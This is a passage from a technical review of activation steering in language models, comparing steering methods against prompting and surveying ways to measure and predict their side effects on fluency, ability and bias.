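A much wider comparison appeared in October 2026. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using 500 concepts. The methods fall into four families: directions computed without training, trained directions, networks that produce a push from a description, and baselines that leave the activations alone, such as prompting and fine-tuning. Of the suite's 15 measures, one rates the concept and three test whether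 the effect survives prompts in other languages, less training data and different training examples. The other eleven measure side effects:

- For the text, relevance to the instruction and fluency.
- For ability, general knowledge, language understanding, easy maths problems and compliance with instructions that a program can check.
- For safety and reliability, truthfulness, two bias scores, the share of harmful requests the model answers and the share of harmless ones it refuses.

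The researchers divide the loss on each of the eleven measures by the length of its scale and average the results. For example, if fluency falls from 1.9 to 1.5 on a scale of 0 to 2, knowledge accuracy falls from 60% to 55%, and nothing else changes, the composite is (0.20 + 0.05) / 11 = 0.023. A gain on one measure offsets a loss on another, so the composite can be small even when several measures have changed.

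Some activation steering methods expressed the concept more strongly than prompting, but all of them had a larger composite side effect. A-PSR, the method that came closest to beating prompting, learns a change to the activations at every layer and adjusts its strength for each token. On the larger model, it raised the concept rating by 1.30 points out of 2, with a composite side effect of 0.12, meaning that the measures worsened by an average of 12% of their range. The composite weights all measures equally, so Yang and colleagues also tried a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of them, no steering method beat prompting on both concept strength and side effects. That share fell to between 89% and 92% when the weights heavily favoured a few measures.

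Side effects generally worsen as steering gets stronger, but some weak steering improved scores. On the smaller model, certain vectors raised knowledge accuracy slightly, and reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss. This dependence on the vector's sign suggests that the concept and the ability overlap, because a general disturbance should do similar harm in both directions.

The next table gives results for the smaller model in English and averaged over Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Changes are relative to the unsteered model, on scales from 0 to 2.

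| Method | Concept gain: English / other | Relevance loss: English / other | Fluency loss: English / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| FLAS | 1.06 / 0.47 | 0.67 / 0.57 | 0.15 / 0.28 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 / 0.17 | 0.15 / 0.31 | 0.13 / 0.28 |

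The difference-of-means vector induced the concept equally well in other languages but did more than twice as much damage there, so someone who measured only the concept would wrongly conclude that the vector had transferred perfectly.

FLAS did worse than prompting in Yang and colleagues' tests, although Jin and colleagues had reported that it beat prompting. It raised the AxBench score in English by 0.62 on the smaller model and 0.85 on the larger one, compared with 0.84 and 1.03 for prompting. Yang and colleagues seem to have trained FLAS on only 500 concepts, and Jin and colleagues found that it needed at least 1,900 to overtake prompting.

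### Predicting side effects in advance

Ong and colleagues needed about 128,000 generated texts per model to measure the side effects of every vector, so they also tried to forecast these effects from at most about 2,000 unsteered texts. They fitted a linear map W that predicts a later layer's activations from those at the steering layer, and a probe r for each behaviour at the later layer. The forecast for steering with a vector v is (Wv) · r. Because v represents the steered behaviour and r the affected one, the forecast effect of steering behaviour A on behaviour B can differ from that of steering B on A. Among the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was worse at predicting which effects would be largest than a method that used only how sensitive each behaviour generally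 is.

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (June 2026), Duan asked whether statistics that take even less computation could predict the side effects of steering with SAE features. Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models, adding each feature's decoder direction with strength 1 at the last token of many texts, and recorded two properties.

Stability measures whether a feature does the same thing in every text. Let Δ_i be the change in all the logits in text i, and Δ̄ the average change over the texts. Then

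stability = average over i of |cos(Δ_i, Δ̄)|

A stability of 1 means that every change lies along a single line, but the changes can point in opposite directions because the measure uses the absolute value of each cosine. If a feature raises the logit for "bride" by 2 in one text and lowers it by 1 in another, the average change is +0.5 and the two cosines are 1 and −1, so the stability is 1. The signed version, which omits the absolute value, gives 0. Duan reports both versions but uses the absolute one to choose features.

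Collateral spread is the number of features in a fixed set at a later layer that change by more than 0.05, divided by the average length of the logit change. A feature that changes 12 others by more than this threshold and changes the logits by a vector of average length 4 has a spread of 3. Without the division, the metric would favor features that have no effect.

The predictors can be computed without steering. They include how crowded a feature's neighbourhood is (the average overlap with the most similar decoder directions), the lengths of its logit-lens, encoder and decoder vectors, and how often it fires together with other features. A regression on these statistics predicted the number of moved features with a rank correlation of 0.56 in GPT-2 small, 0.61 in Pythia-70M, 0.38 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.63 in Llama 3.1 8B. Duan then picked features that the regression hadn't seen, some predicted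 to be clean and others messy, and steered with both groups in new texts.

| Model | Strongest single statistic | Where the features predicted to be clean did better |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Crowding (0.47 with moved features) | Stability and spread |
| Pythia-70M | Logit-lens length (0.39 with moved features) | Stability |
| Gemma 2 2B | Encoder length (0.35 with signed stability) | Spread, slightly |
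| Llama 3.1 8B | Logit-lens length (0.46 with moved features) | Spread |

The general procedure carried over to every model, but the best statistic didn't. Duan attributes this to differences between the dictionaries. GPT-2 and Pythia have the most crowded dictionaries, so crowding distinguishes their features. Gemma's directions overlap much less, but many more of its features fire together. Llama's features differ most in their direct effect on the logits. The models also used three types of SAE, one for GPT-2 and Pythia, another for Gemma and a third for Llama, so the comparison can't cleanly separate the model's influence from the dictionary's. Duan also tested Llama with a dictionary four times as large as its original one of about 32,000 features. The predictions still worked, but choosing features by them now improved stability instead of spread, so changing the dictionary alone can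 change which predictions are useful.

Steering in practice may also be stronger than in these tests. In GPT-2, the advantage in spread had already weakened at strength 2.

### Contamination

Joshi and colleagues propose a check to run during steering. Each SAE feature i gets a relevance score s_i between 0 and 1, based on how much more it fires on text about the topic than on general text, with the most relevant feature at 1. Their method then raises every feature by αs_i. Contamination is the average remaining activation, weighted by irrelevance:

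contamination = (1 / (T·d)) × sum over tokens t and features i of z_ti (1 − s_i)

Here T is the number of tokens, d the number of features, and z_ti the activation of feature i at token t after steering.

Suppose a dictionary has four features with relevance scores of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and only the two irrelevant ones are active, at 1 each. For a single token, contamination is (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. Steering at α = 4 changes the activations to 4, 2, 1 and 1, and contamination rises to (0 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.75 because the half-relevant feature now contributes. If the text then turns to the topic and the irrelevant features become inactive, contamination drops to 0.25.

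Contamination can therefore fall only when the text changes, never from the push itself, so the measure is hard to interpret alone. Joshi and colleagues combine it with the gain in similarity to texts on the topic and with the share of distinct word pairs, which falls when a model repeats itself.

| Case | Strength | Contamination | Gain in topic similarity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
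| GPT-2, medical, successful | 5 | 0.002 | 0.237 | 0.376 |
| Gemma 3 1B, medical, too weak | 50 | 0.332 | about 0 | 0.720 |
| Gemma 3 1B, medical, successful | 500 | 0.301 | 0.238 | 0.576 |
| Gemma 2 2B, legal, too strong | 100 | 1.029 | −0.075 | 0.230 |

The contamination score clearly identifies the collapsed text, but in Gemma 3 it is nearly the same for failed steering (0.332) and successful steering (0.301). It also can't be compared across models, because Gemma 3's SAE activations are about 160 times as large as GPT-2's and the formula doesn't correct for that. The gain in topic similarity separates weak from successful steering far better.

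### What a word count misses

A keyword detector can't measure these effects because it only checks whether listed words occur. "The bride's solution has a pH of 9" gets the same score whether or not 9 is correct. A detector for gender words can't measure a change in age bias, and changes in other features may not affect the text. Comparing the score with the baseline rate doesn't help, because the baseline counts the same words.

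The most common side effect that Ong and colleagues found is a change in how much the model writes. Presence scores rise with length, so steering that makes the model write more can improve the score.

Goyal and Daumé distinguish three kinds of specificity that a report of steering should check. General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities survive. Control specificity means that properties related to the target stay as they were, and robustness means that they still do when the prompts change. For a wedding vector, a researcher could test these as follows:

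- Have the model reason through general knowledge questions and write out full answers, with the vector at the same strength as in the wedding test.
- Ask about divorce, funerals and single people, and compare the tone and opinions of the answers with the unsteered model's.
- Repeat both tests in another language and in long conversations.
- Run the same tests on a model whose prompt asks for weddings, and on one steered with a random vector of equal length.
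- Report each score separately, including improvements, at several strengths.
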